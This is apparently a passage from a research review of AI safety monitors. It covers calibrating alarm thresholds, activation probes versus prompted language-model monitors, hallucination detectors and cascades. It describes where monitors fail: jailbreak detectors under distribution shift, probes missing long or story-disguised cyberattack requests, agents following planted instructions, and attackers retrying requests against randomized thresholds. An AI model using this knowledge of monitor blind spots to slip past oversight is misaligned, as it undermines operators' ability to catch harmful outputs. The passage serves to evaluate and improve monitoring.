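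The same arithmetic applies to the fixed FPR of a yes-or-no monitor. If the monitor raises no false alarms on 59 independent acceptable tasks, we can say with 95% confidence that its FPR is at most 5%.

### Stopping an output while the model is writing it

Some monitors score an output repeatedly as it grows, so that the operator can stop generation early. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) studies the simplest version. After each step of reasoning or turn of a conversation, a separate model estimates the probability that the output is safe, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time this estimate falls below a threshold. The alarm unit is the whole output, so an acceptable output counts as a false alarm if its estimate falls below the threshold at any point.

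They choose the threshold by conformal risk control, a general method for keeping an average error rate below a limit. If the monitor would raise an alarm on k of n acceptable calibration outputs, the operator picks the most sensitive threshold for which

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

where ε is the budget. With 99 acceptable outputs and a 5% budget, k can be as high as 4, whereas the order-statistic bound would allow only one. The minimum is also lower, at 19 acceptable outputs for a 5% budget and 99 for a 1% budget.

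It needs fewer examples because its guarantee is weaker. The FPR is at most ε on average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn, but the operator has only one. With k = 4 and n = 99, the probability that the true FPR exceeds 5% is still about 44%. Schirmer and colleagues also test a version that limits this probability by using an upper confidence bound on the FPR instead of the FPR itself. They recommend it when a single safety violation is very harmful and calibration data is plentiful.

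Both versions assume that the labelled calibration outputs are exchangeable with the outputs the monitor will score in use, meaning that any order of the combined set would be equally likely. A change in users, prompts or the target model can break this assumption, as can longer outputs, because each extra step is another chance for a false alarm.

In the experiments, the false-alarm limits held where the assumption did. One test used maths problems, of which Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% and Mistral-7B only 26%. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a summary of the study, gives approximate results for a 20% false-alarm limit. The monitor caught about 80% of Mistral's wrong solutions, after an average of 35% of the reasoning. A more complex method that uses the whole history of scores caught the same share after 40%. On conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful replies, the simple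 monitor caught only 32% of the harmful ones, compared with 54% for the complex method, but it raised its alarms much earlier. A 20% limit is far higher than most operators could accept.

The guarantee limits only false alarms, so the monitor may still miss many bad outputs. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced the separate model's estimates with Mistral's own token probabilities, the share of wrong solutions caught fell from over 90% to about 50% at a false-alarm limit near 30%. An operator can instead limit missed detections by calibrating on bad outputs, but then has no control over false alarms.

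### Four monitors with locked thresholds

Gao tested the order-statistic bound on activation monitors in four settings, at 95% confidence and with budgets of 5% and 10%. In each setting, one monitor used text and other visible information, one used activations, and one used both. Gao fixed every threshold on calibration data and measured both rates on a separate test set.

| Setting | What the monitor predicts | Alarm unit | Acceptable calibration units |
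|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | Whether a user's message is high-stakes | Message | 69 |
| LASR | Whether Llama-3.2-3B will refuse a request | Request | 372 |
| AgentDojo | Whether a Qwen2.5-7B agent will carry out a planted instruction | Ten attempts at one task | 100 |
| ST-WebAgentBench | Whether a browser agent will fail its task | Group of tasks with the same template | 23 |

In the first two settings, a "bad" case is a high-stakes message or a refusal, neither of which is harmful in itself. The AgentDojo monitors read the agent's state just after it received a tool result containing the planted instruction. If a task had both safe and unsafe attempts, its highest-scoring safe attempt could cause a false alarm and its highest-scoring unsafe attempt could count as a detection.

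The next table shows the test results. The text monitors for refusals and both kinds of agent also used forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Setting | Monitor | AUROC | FPR / TPR, 5% budget | FPR / TPR, 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | Text | 0.940 | 0.3% / 37.8% | 5.0% / 66.6% |
| | Activations | 0.945 | 1.0% / 50.0% | 2.0% / 64.6% |
| | Combined | 0.957 | 0.7% / 64.2% | 2.3% / 74.2% |
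| LASR | Text | 0.899 | 4.7% / 61.3% | 11.8% / 74.1% |
| | Activations | 0.934 | 1.8% / 71.9% | 8.7% / 77.8% |
| | Combined | 0.935 | 2.4% / 71.9% | 9.1% / 78.2% |
| AgentDojo | Text | 0.786 | 2.7% / 5.3% | 20.0% / 57.9% |
| | Activations | 0.803 | 0% / 5.3% | 18.7% / 52.6% |
| | Combined | 0.799 | 0% / 2.6% | 20.0% / 57.9% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | Text | 0.850 | No threshold | No threshold |
| | Activations | 0.874 | No threshold | No threshold |
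| | Combined | 0.871 | No threshold | No threshold |

Gao decided in advance that a successful monitor should catch at least 80% of bad cases at both budgets. No monitor met this threshold, and the reasons differed between settings.

### Too little data, overlapping scores or a changed distribution

ST-WebAgentBench had too little calibration data for Gao to set a threshold. It had 23 acceptable templates, but a 10% false-alarm budget requires 29 and a 5% budget requires 59. The AUROC of 0.874 was similar to those in other settings, so nobody could have told from it that the monitor wasn't ready to use.

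Calibration data were also scarce for high-stakes messages, though less obviously. With 69 calibration examples, only the highest score met the 5% budget as a threshold, and the combined monitor's actual FPR there was 0.7%. At the threshold for the 10% budget, the monitor caught 74.2% of high-stakes messages with an FPR of 2.3%, still well under 5%. A larger calibration set might have let the operator catch about ten percentage points more without exceeding the 5% budget.

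The refusal monitors had plenty of calibration data, and their main problem at the 5% budget was that refusals and acceptable requests had overlapping scores. Without the bound's safety margin, the activation monitor would still have caught only 74.8%, short of the 80% target. It also missed the target after Gao moved more of the available data into calibration. The margin mattered more at the 10% budget, where a threshold without it caught 81.3% but had an FPR of 11.4%. The retuned refusal monitor, whose AUROC fell as its detection improved, also passed 80%, but only at the 10% budget.

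In the published LASR test set, 207 of the 969 requests also appeared in the training data. When Gao repeated the analysis on the other 762, the combined monitor caught 70.7% and 77.4% at the two budgets, only slightly less than before.

On AgentDojo, the calibration and test sets used different tasks, and the distribution had changed between them. The activation monitor's threshold should have kept the false-positive rate below 10%, but it flagged 14 of the 75 tasks that had a safe attempt, or 18.7%. If both sets had come from the same distribution, 14 or more false alarms would occur only about 0.2% of the time. The combined monitor flagged 15 of the 75.

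The AgentDojo results were also very sensitive to the threshold. The thresholds for the 5% and 10% budgets were the second- and fifth-highest of 100 calibration scores. Moving from the first to the second raised the activation monitor's false alarms from 0 to 14 and its detections from 2 to 20 out of 38. A threshold between them might have made the monitor useful, but the calibration data gave no way to know where to place it.

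The AgentDojo monitor mentioned earlier, with an AUROC of 0.922 and none of 38 cases caught, was a secondary version that averaged activations over the agent's whole input. Comparing those two figures is slightly unfair, because the AUROC is computed over single attempts while the detections are counted by task. The other AgentDojo AUROCs in the table are computed over tasks and are about 0.8. But the secondary version still caught only 4 of the 38 at the 10% budget, so the difference in units is not enough to explain its poor detection.

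The number of attempts counted per task also affected the results. When Gao recalculated them using only the first attempt at each task, the text monitor caught 5 of 14 bad cases at the 5% false-alarm budget, compared with 2 of 38 when all ten attempts counted. Across recalculations that each used a different single attempt, its TPR at the 10% budget ranged from 5% to 94%. Gao made these calculations after the results were known, so they can't establish which unit of evaluation is best, but they do show that the TPR for ten attempts can't be used to estimate the TPR for a system that makes only one.

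False alarms can also be concentrated in one group of tasks even when the overall rate is low. At the 5% budget, both of the text monitor's false alarms on AgentDojo came from tasks in Slack, a workplace messaging tool. Its FPR was 14.3% on those tasks and 2.7% overall. The bound applies only to the overall rate, so an operator who wants a 5% limit in every group needs enough calibration data for each group.

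The study is too limited to estimate how often activation monitors fail. The target models had only 3 to 7 billion parameters in the two settings about refusals and planted instructions, and Gao had seen earlier results on the first two benchmarks before designing the analysis. AgentDojo had two fewer bad cases than Gao's minimum, and ST-WebAgentBench had 28 acceptable test templates, one fewer than the plan required. Gao also didn't measure the burden of reviewing alarms or blocking actions, so an operator can't use the tests to decide which trade-off to choose.

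### Thresholds on new data

Larger tests confirm that a threshold can fail when the inputs change. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. They set thresholds for a 5% FPR on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, and then applied them to ordinary prompts from chatbot users. One detector, MTK, compares a prompt's activations with those of stored harmless and malicious prompts. Its FPR on the users' prompts ranged from 11.6% to 27.2%, depending on the target model. Dolly prompts got lower scores than users' prompts, possibly in part because 300 of MTK's 800 stored harmless prompts also came from Dolly, so a threshold based on Dolly was too low for users' prompts.

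Setting the threshold on real users' prompts brought MTK's FPR back to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but on Llama-2 it reduced the average TPR over twelve kinds of attack from 96.5% to 57.0%. The 96.5% TPR came with an FPR of 23.6%, not 5%, so reporting it alone would be misleading.

A small error in the threshold can change the TPR greatly when similar attacks have similar scores. For one kind of attack on Llama-2, MTK had a TPR of 11.4% at an FPR of 5.4%, but 100% at an FPR of 7.6%. The AUROC for that attack was 0.942, which is compatible with either result.

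Text-only detectors have the same problem. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) describes one whose threshold produced no alarms on 192 calibration replies from each of two models. If those replies had been drawn independently from the distribution the detector faced in use, the true FPR would have been below 1.6% with 95% confidence. On replies to new kinds of requests with new source formats, the measured FPR was 7.8% for one model and 35.9% for the other. The calibration set was large enough, but it didn't resemble the later data.

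Updating the target model can raise a detector's FPR even when the prompts stay the same. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained probes to flag harmful prompts, set their thresholds for a 1% FPR, and then updated the underlying model. In the worst of 18 comparisons, the FPR rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any comparison. An update can have this effect by raising every score by the same amount, which preserves the ranking but pushes more harmless prompts over the fixed threshold. The FPR at least doubled in eight of nine comparisons in the first phase of the study and two of nine in the second.

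Shire and Kim corrected the threshold by running the stored harmless prompts through the updated model and setting it again on the new scores. This required no new labels and brought the average FPR to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target in all nine first-phase comparisons. But it works only if the stored prompts still resemble the ones that users send. If they don't, as in the test with Dolly, the operator needs new examples.

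A wide safety margin can also keep a threshold within its error limit despite some change in the data. *CARE* (2026), a study of medical summaries, moved thresholds for detecting omitted information between datasets and stayed within a 15% limit on missed omissions in 19 of 20 cases, with 15.5% missed in the other. The original miss rates were well below the limit, which left room for them to rise but made the thresholds inefficient. The study still recommends recalibrating for each new setting, because the margin is not guaranteed to be wide enough.

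The right repair depends on what has changed. If bad outputs only become more common, the threshold still keeps the false-alarm rate within its limit. *Available Guardrails* (2026) tested a related case, a classifier that answers only when confident. When 30% of requests were outside its scope, its precision fell to 0.753. Reweighting the calibration data to match the new mix restored precision to 0.935, but the classifier then answered only 45.5% of requests. Reweighting doesn't help when the requests look the same but the right answers have changed. After a small change of this kind, fresh labels restored most of the precision, but about half the answers were lost. After a larger change, the classifier stopped answering altogether.

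An operator who continuously updates the threshold also needs to know whether withheld outputs were correct. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) tested 16 transfers to new data, and both ordinary conformal risk control and an adaptive version exceeded their limits in 14. A system that withheld any output it couldn't certify had no violations, and it released 65% to 97% of outputs where the target was feasible. But it needed feedback on whether every output was correct, including the ones it withheld. The paper proves that with feedback only on released outputs, no method that ever releases anything can keep the guarantee under arbitrary change. An operator who wants that guarantee would have to check withheld outputs too, or use an automatic verifier reliable enough to replace those checks.

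## Do detectors with more access do better on the same outputs?

*OpenHalDet*, released in June 2026, compares the three access levels on identical outputs. Li and colleagues ran 16 hallucination detectors on 17 datasets, with four open models from the Llama and Qwen families as targets. Eight datasets cover question answering, and the other nine cover retrieved documents, summaries, mathematics, science, code, tool calls by agents and reading passages in many languages.

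For each prompt, the target model wrote one main answer and five further samples. Li and colleagues stored these with their token probabilities and hidden states, and each detector could read only the stored data its access level allowed. A black-box detector and a probe were therefore scored on the same answer and the same label, which removes most of the differences that make scores from separate papers hard to compare.

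### Family averages and best scores

The table shows AUROCs averaged over the 17 datasets. Each cell gives the average for all detectors at that access level, then the AUROC of the best single detector.

| Target model | Black-box | Gray-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.661 / 0.693 | 0.665 / 0.684 | 0.659 / 0.755 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.676 / 0.719 | 0.678 / 0.732 | 0.690 / 0.784 |
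| Qwen3-8B | 0.606 / 0.625 | 0.646 / 0.718 | 0.650 / 0.757 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.618 / 0.627 | 0.652 / 0.706 | 0.658 / 0.757 |

The best detector on every model is a white-box one, by 0.04 to 0.06. Access to activations makes little difference to the averages, however. The white-box average is never more than about 0.01 above the gray-box one, and on Llama-3.2-3B it is the lowest of the three.

Both can be true because a detector with more access can use the extra information badly. On Llama-3.2-3B, white-box scores range from 0.567 for CCS to 0.755 for MIND, a small neural network that reads the final layer's activations. More access can't lower the best achievable score, since a detector could ignore the information it doesn't need, but it doesn't help a method that uses the wrong signal.

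A family's average also depends on which methods the researchers included. If Li and colleagues had left out stated confidence, the weakest black-box method, the black-box average on Llama-3.2-3B would have been 0.688, the highest of the three families. Comparing best scores instead favors the white-box family, which had more chances of a lucky high score because it had eight methods and the black-box family had only four (counting two versions of SelfCheckGPT). But luck is unlikely to explain the white-box lead, because SAPLMA and MIND each beat every black-box and gray-box detector on all four models.

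The advantage of more access varies a lot between tasks. On tool calls by Llama-3.1-8B, SAPLMA scored 0.932 and the best detector that doesn't use activations, perplexity, scored 0.832. On one-sentence news summaries by Llama-3.2-3B, the NLI version of SelfCheckGPT scored 0.700 and the best white-box detector scored 0.624. TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions, was especially hard for gray-box detectors: none scored above 0.592 on Llama-3.2-3B, while MIND scored 0.753. The low gray-box scores would make sense if the model states misconceptions confidently.

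Li and colleagues also tested a much larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, on seven of the datasets. A white-box detector came first on all seven, but on three of them it beat the best gray-box detector by less than 0.015.

### The cost of repeated sampling

Li and colleagues measured running times on Llama-3.2-3B with up to 100 examples from each of four of the datasets. The times below include preparing the detector's input.

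| Detector | Access | Extra responses per example | Extra tokens per example | Seconds per 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Gray-box | 0 | 0 | 4.5 |
| SAPLMA | White-box | 0 | 0 | 4.6 |
| Stated confidence | Black-box | 1 | 3 | 10.9 |
| P(True) | Gray-box | 1 | 68 | 173.9 |
| EigenScore | White-box | 5 | 224 | 433.7 |
| SelfCheckGPT, NLI | Black-box | 5 | 224 | 441.1 |
| Semantic entropy | Gray-box | 5 | 224 | 443.8 |

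A detector's running time depends on how much extra text the model has to generate and hardly at all on the detector's level of access. The three detectors that need five samples come from three different access levels, and each takes nearly 100 times as long as perplexity. The extra time often improves detection only slightly. On Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity had a higher average AUROC than every detector that uses repeated samples.

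The timings are only a rough guide. SAR, another detector that needs five samples, is listed at 5.1 seconds, presumably because its run reused samples already on disk.

### Access mixed with supervision

The best white-box detectors had another advantage besides access to activations. Li and colleagues trained them on labelled answers from the same dataset used to test them, with 60% of each dataset for training and 20% for testing. They did not train any of the black-box or gray-box detectors this way.

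This is easy to miss because the paper's overview of methods lists MIND as unsupervised. According to the appendix, Li and colleagues trained it on the "correct" and "hallucination" labels because MIND's original training method was specific to the setting its developers used. *PARALLAX* (2026), another comparison of hallucination detectors, describes that original method as training on pseudo-labels derived from entropy, which does not require judging whether an answer is true.

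Five of the eight white-box detectors learned directly from the truth labels: SAPLMA, MIND, the semantic entropy probe, PRISM and ICR Probe. Of the other three, EigenScore used no labels, CCS used them only to set its direction, and HaloScope used them only to choose its settings. Averaging these two groups separately gives a different result from averaging all eight together.

| Target model | Black-box | Gray-box | White-box, trained on truth labels | White-box, other |
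|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.661 | 0.665 | 0.688 | 0.610 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.676 | 0.678 | 0.743 | 0.603 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.606 | 0.646 | 0.680 | 0.599 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.618 | 0.652 | 0.693 | 0.599 |

The trained detectors have the highest average on every model, and the other white-box detectors have the lowest. Three methods are too few to conclude that activations are useless without labels, but these results provide no evidence that they help.

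EigenScore and lexical similarity, which compares the samples' wording, allow a cleaner comparison because both use five samples and neither uses labels. On the four models, in the order of the table, lexical similarity scored 0.692, 0.653, 0.609 and 0.627, while EigenScore scored 0.651, 0.623, 0.609 and 0.613. EigenScore never did better than lexical similarity.

The cost measurements used 100 examples per dataset, which left trained detectors such as SAPLMA about 60 to learn from. SAPLMA's average AUROC on the four datasets was 0.583 in these runs, compared with 0.725 on the same datasets in the main results. Perplexity scored 0.773 in the smaller runs and length-normalised entropy 0.815. These figures are very rough because each test set had about 20 examples. Still, someone with 60 labelled answers might do better with perplexity than with a trained detector, even if they could read every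 activation in the model.

The full-size results for Llama-3.2-3B loosely fit this pattern. Li and colleagues give test-set sizes for seven datasets, from which the training sizes can be calculated. A trained white-box detector came first on each of the three datasets with roughly 3,000 or more training examples, but on only one of the four with about 600 or fewer (TruthfulQA).

### The experiment that would separate them

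The design of *OpenHalDet* leaves two combinations of access and supervision empty.

| What the detector reads | Not trained on truth labels | Trained on truth labels |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Stated confidence, SelfCheckGPT, lexical similarity | None |
| Token probabilities | Perplexity, P(True), length-normalised entropy, SAR, semantic entropy | None |
| Activations | EigenScore, CCS, HaloScope | SAPLMA, MIND, semantic entropy probe, PRISM, ICR Probe |

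The most useful addition would be a text classifier that reads the prompt and the answer and is trained on the same labelled 60% of each dataset. If, for example, the best untrained text detector scored 0.69, SAPLMA 0.75 and the new classifier 0.74, most of SAPLMA's lead would come from the labels. If the new classifier scored only 0.69, the lead would come from the activations, provided the classifier was strong, since a weak one would make the activations look more valuable than they are.

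A text classifier should do well, partly because one of the question-answering datasets, SQuAD v2, includes questions that the supplied passage can't answer. A target model that answers such a question is usually wrong, so a classifier could score well by learning to recognise unanswerable questions. A probe could learn the same thing from activations, which would raise its AUROC even though it had detected nothing about the model's knowledge.

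Existing methods could fill the gaps. *PARALLAX* includes DRIFT-logp, a logistic classifier trained on simple statistics of an answer's token probabilities, such as their mean, minimum and variance. It needs no hidden states and adds about 2 milliseconds. The detector in *Grounding Probes* (2026) needs only text from the target model. A separate observer model reads the finished response, and a logistic regression takes the observer's activations, averaged over the response tokens, as input. Running the same kind of probe on the target's own activations would make a close comparison, because the two probes would have the same labels and nearly the same design, and would differ mainly in whose activations they read.

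### How the benchmark set each score's direction

None of the AUROCs in the main table or the more than 1,100 single-dataset results in the appendix is below 0.5. This is suspicious because many of the detectors are close to guessing, and a detector that guesses should score below 0.5 about half the time.

The explanation appears to be that Li and colleagues chose the direction of each score after seeing the test labels. They write, in describing their confidence intervals, that they first fixed the direction on the full test set, using the same rule as in the main evaluation. If a detector tended to give higher scores to correct answers and had an AUROC of 0.40, this rule would reverse its scores, and the reported AUROC would be 0.60. An operator without labelled outputs couldn't do this and would be using a detector that was worse than guessing.

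Reversing scores helps useless detectors most, especially on small test sets. Llama-3.2-3B's test set for HumanEval, a collection of programming problems, has 33 examples. The published scores imply that 10 are right and 23 wrong, or vice versa. With so few examples, the AUROC of a detector that guesses at random has a standard error of about 0.11. After reversal, its expected AUROC is about 0.59 instead of 0.50.

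This makes the weaker detectors look better than they are at all three access levels, so the gaps between good and bad methods may be larger than the tables show. It probably doesn't explain the lead of SAPLMA and MIND, because a detector trained on labels has already learned which direction means "false".

### Other weaknesses

GPT-4o-mini assigned the labels, so they include the errors a model judge makes. It also labelled the code, and the description of the labelling doesn't mention running the programs, which would have been a more reliable check. Li and colleagues dropped any answer that amounted to "I don't know". This avoids counting refusals as falsehoods, but refusals will occur in real use, and the benchmark doesn't measure how a detector would score them.

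Every result comes from one random seed. The confidence intervals reflect how much the scores might vary with different test examples, but not with repeated sampling, labelling or training. This matters most for trained detectors. The semantic entropy probe's average ranges from 0.622 on Qwen3-8B to 0.778 on Llama-3.1-8B, and with one run per model, we can't tell how much of that difference is due to the model.

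The overall averages also give each dataset equal weight, regardless of size. All 17 scores for Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, are multiples of 1/128. A test set with 64 possible pairs of one right and one wrong answer would produce such scores, and it could contain at most 65 answers. The corresponding test set for Llama-3.2-3B had 996. P(True)'s AUROC of 0.969 on the small set counts as much towards its average as its result on any larger one.

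Some of the published numbers may be wrong or mislabelled. HaloScope's AUROC is the same to four digits for the two Llama models on nine of the 17 datasets. Since the models wrote different answers, the most likely cause is a copying or caching error. On Qwen3-8B, length-normalised entropy matches perplexity exactly on 13 datasets. When the samples' token probabilities are missing, the software uses the main answer's instead, which produces the same ranking as perplexity. If that happened here, the row for length-normalised entropy mostly repeats the perplexity row.

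Extra access may also have made semantic entropy less accurate. The software weights each sample by its likelihood, and if it uses the likelihood of the whole text, small differences per token add up. For example, two 100-token answers that disagree might have average log-probabilities of −0.2 and −0.3 per token. Their totals are −20 and −30, so the first gets about 22,000 times the weight of the second. The entropy is then about 0.0005, whereas weighting the two answers equally would give 0.69. This might explain why semantic entropy scored only 0.51 to 0.52 on mathematics with the Llama models, whose answers include the working.

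### A larger gap in endoscopy

A second benchmark found a much bigger advantage for activations. *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (Lawal, Oli and colleagues, 2026) tested nine detectors on five vision-language models, which take images as well as text. The models answered 4,392 questions about 366 images of the digestive tract. Two of the detectors were black-box, six gray-box and one, ReXTrust, white-box. The table gives the best AUROC at each level of access.

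| Target model | Black-box | Gray-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 0.501 | 0.595 | 0.930 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0.763 | 0.616 | 0.905 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 0.555 | 0.563 | 0.799 |
| MedGemma-27B | 0.562 | 0.809 | 0.904 |
| Lingshu-32B | 0.453 | 0.747 | 0.914 |

ReXTrust beat the best alternative by 0.195 on average, and by at least 0.095 on every model. Lawal and colleagues attribute the gap to ReXTrust's access to hidden states. But they also trained it on up to 2,400 labelled answers per model from the same dataset, and none of the other eight detectors had such training. Their significance tests show that the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but not whether access or training caused it.

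The dataset makes this problem worse than it is in *OpenHalDet*. Each image comes with 12 structured questions, and the same types of question presumably recur across images. Suppose a model gets half of the question types wrong 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time. A detector given only the question type would have an AUROC of 0.81. ReXTrust could learn such a pattern, because its inputs include the hidden state at the end of the prompt. Lawal and colleagues kept all the questions about one image in the same training fold, but this doesn't prevent a detector from learning which types of question are hard.

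The labels may also favour ReXTrust. They come from GREEN, a model built to evaluate radiology reports. Any answer with a GREEN score below 1 counts as a hallucination. ReXTrust was trained on GREEN's labels, so it may repeat GREEN's mistakes. In one example, Lingshu-32B answered "Colon" for an image of the cecum, the pouch where the large intestine begins. GREEN marked this as an error, although the answer is arguably imprecise rather than false.

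That example also shows one reason the untrained detectors struggled. Lingshu-32B gave "Colon" in eight of ten samples, and SelfCheckGPT scored the answer as very consistent. Lawal and colleagues call this confident confabulation. But such cases make up only 8.9% of the hallucinated answers across the five models, so they can't fully explain the poor scores.

Unlike Li and colleagues, Lawal and colleagues left scores below 0.5 unchanged. RadFlag, a black-box detector designed for medical images, scored 0.370 on MedGemma-4B. Under *OpenHalDet*'s apparent rule, it would have scored 0.630, the highest on that model among detectors that don't use activations.

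### An earlier competition with two access tracks

Researchers had tried to measure the value of access before these benchmarks, in a 2024 competition called SHROOM. In the competition, described in *SemEval-2024 Task 6* (Mickus, Zosa and colleagues, 2024), 42 teams tried to detect hallucinations in the outputs of small models that translated sentences, paraphrased them or defined words. Teams in the model-agnostic track had only text. In the model-aware track, they also got the name of the public model that wrote each output, so they could download it and inspect its internals.

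The best accuracy was 0.847 in the model-agnostic track and 0.813 in the model-aware track. The tracks used different models and different outputs, so these figures aren't directly comparable. But the model-aware outputs don't seem to have been harder, because the organisers' simple baseline scored 0.745 on them and 0.697 on the model-agnostic outputs. The 38 teams that entered both tracks ranked very similarly in each (correlation 0.884). Mickus and colleagues conclude that access to the model was "of limited help", but they add that few teams tried to use it. The result therefore reflects what teams did in a three-week competition more than what the models' internals contain.

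The task also left little room for model internals to improve detection. Teams received a reference text for each output, and annotators judged whether the reference supported everything in the output. A good text classifier can often judge this by comparing the two. Five annotators labelled each output, and they split three to two on about 30% of them. A system that judged all the other outputs correctly and guessed on these would have an accuracy of about 0.85, almost exactly that of the winning text-only system.

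## How do probes compare with separate language models as monitors, once cost is counted?

A probe adds little computation because it reads activations that the target model already computes as it processes the prompt and writes the reply. In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe with 5,377 weights on Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google. Scoring one activation vector with this probe takes about 5,400 multiplications. A separate language model prompted as a monitor has to read the whole text again, passing every token through its own weights. A monitor with 8 billion weights does about 8 billion multiplications per token, or 1.5 million times as many as the probe. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) also reports that probes reduce computation by a factor of about a million.

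Probes save computation only if the operator already has the activations. To probe saved transcripts from a 70-billion-parameter model, a researcher would have to run that model again, which takes about nine times as much computation as reading them with an 8-billion-parameter monitor. Probes also need upkeep because, unlike a text monitor, each probe is tied to one saved version of the target model (*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, 2026). One result is the threshold failures that Shire and Kim found after updates.

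Prompted probing, in which a probe reads a model's activations after a question about the text, falls between ordinary probes and separate language models in the compute it needs. Suppose an operator checks a 1,000-token conversation for ten kinds of harm, with 50 tokens of instructions for each. If the instructions come before the conversation, the model has to reread the conversation ten times and process 10,500 extra tokens in total. Tillman and Mossing point out that if all the instructions come at the end, the model can reread the conversation once for all ten questions, which reduces the total to 1,500. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) adds the question to a temporary copy of the target model's stored working state, so the model doesn't reread the conversation. The paper calls this free, but the model still has to process the 500 tokens of instructions.

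Tillman and Mossing recommend prompted probing to anyone who can spare the extra computation. They found that asking the model was a reasonable baseline, but that probes could do substantially better with enough labelled data.

### Cyberattack requests to Gemini

In January 2026, Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a detailed comparison of probes and prompted monitors. The monitors screened users' prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash for requests for help with cyberattacks. Because these prompts are inputs to the model, the results are only indirect evidence about monitoring outputs.

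The researchers deliberately made the training, validation and test data differ. They trained the probes on about 3,200 examples, nearly all short. For ordinary traffic, they set the thresholds on prompts unrelated to coding and tested on coding prompts. The test data also included jailbreaks and very long prompts, in which a request might come before, after or between whole code repositories. The ordinary long prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens.

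Each probe's threshold was set to minimise a weighted average of its error rates. The stated weights are 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. However, the published test errors match the individual error rates only if each set of attacks has a weight of 2, not 5. With that weight, one extra percentage point of false alarms on a set of ordinary prompts counts as much as 25 points of missed attacks on one attack set.

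The table shows some of the test results. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the "disguised attacks" by turning short attack requests into stories.

| Monitor | False alarms, short ordinary prompts | False alarms, long ordinary prompts | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | Missed disguised attacks | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% | 2.04% |
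| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 0.2% | 0.2% | 16.0% | 13.4% | 33.9% | 2.21% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 0.7% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 55.4% | 41.8% | 3.71% |
| Linear probe, mean | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% | 6.18% |

The probe that the researchers selected for further experiments performed nearly as well as Flash and Pro at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. Kramár and colleagues write that another of their probes outperformed all the language models, but in their main results Flash and Pro both have lower errors than every probe. If missed attacks count for one-fifth as much, the selected probe's error is 0.88%, compared with 0.94% for Pro and 1.32% for Flash. However, at the threshold for this weighting, the probe misses 70% of the disguised attacks.

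The standard probes performed poorly on long prompts. The attention probe raised no false alarms on long ordinary prompts but missed 88% of long attacks, presumably because the harmless tokens outweighed the short harmful request. The paper says this probe's weighting causes false alarms on long texts, which these results don't show. A probe that used the highest token score missed only 0.4% of long attacks but flagged 7.8% of long ordinary prompts.

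The selected probe applies attention weighting within windows of ten tokens and uses the highest window score, which kept both error rates low. Training an ordinary attention probe on long texts also worked, with a weighted error of 2.38%, but made training 22 times as expensive. That probe may also have been tested on different long attacks. The other monitors' miss rates fit a test set of 231 prompts, but its published miss rate of 1.34% is impossible with that number.

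The error bars are wide, and they measure different things for the two kinds of monitor. For probes, they show how the result might vary if the researchers trained another 100 versions and picked the one that did best on the validation data. For language models, they show how the result might vary with a different sample of test prompts. A probe's score also depends on the test sample, so its error bars leave out part of the uncertainty. The results are good evidence that a probe can come close to a prompted Gemini model on this task, but not that either is better.

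### Sending the doubtful cases to a language model

An operator doesn't have to choose between a probe and a language model. In a cascade, the probe scores every request and the operator sets two thresholds. The operator's software passes requests below the lower threshold, raises an alarm on those above the upper one, and sends the rest to the language model for a decision. The average cost per request is

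cost = c_probe + d × c_LM

where d is the share of requests sent on. If a language model call costs 1, the probe costs 0.0001 and the probe defers 8% of requests, the cost is 0.0001 + 0.08 × 1 = 0.0801, or about one-twelfth of the cost of sending everything to the language model. Almost all of it comes from the deferred requests, so making the probe cheaper would hardly help.

Kramár and colleagues report that a cascade of their probe and Flash had a lower test loss than Flash alone, at roughly one-fiftieth of the inference cost. They say that the lowest-error setting deferred 8% of prompts to Flash in one place and about 3% in another. By the formula, a cost of one-fiftieth would require deferring only about 2%. The one-fiftieth figure may describe a cheaper setting that still beats Flash, or the deferred prompts may have been shorter than average.

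A cascade can beat the better of its two parts because the probe's mistakes are concentrated among its middling scores, which it defers to Flash, and because the probe is sometimes right at the extremes where Flash is wrong. If the probe deferred a random 8% of requests instead, the error would be about 0.92 × 2.64% + 0.08 × 2.04% = 2.59%, which is worse than the 2.04% for Flash alone.

To find the thresholds, the researchers start by sending every request to the language model. They then move requests to the probe, working inward from its highest and lowest scores and always choosing the end where each saved call adds the least error. Moving a request can even reduce the error. An operator with a fixed budget might need to switch at random between two pairs of thresholds, but an attacker could then repeat a request until it got the more lenient pair. The setting with the lowest error doesn't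 need random switching.

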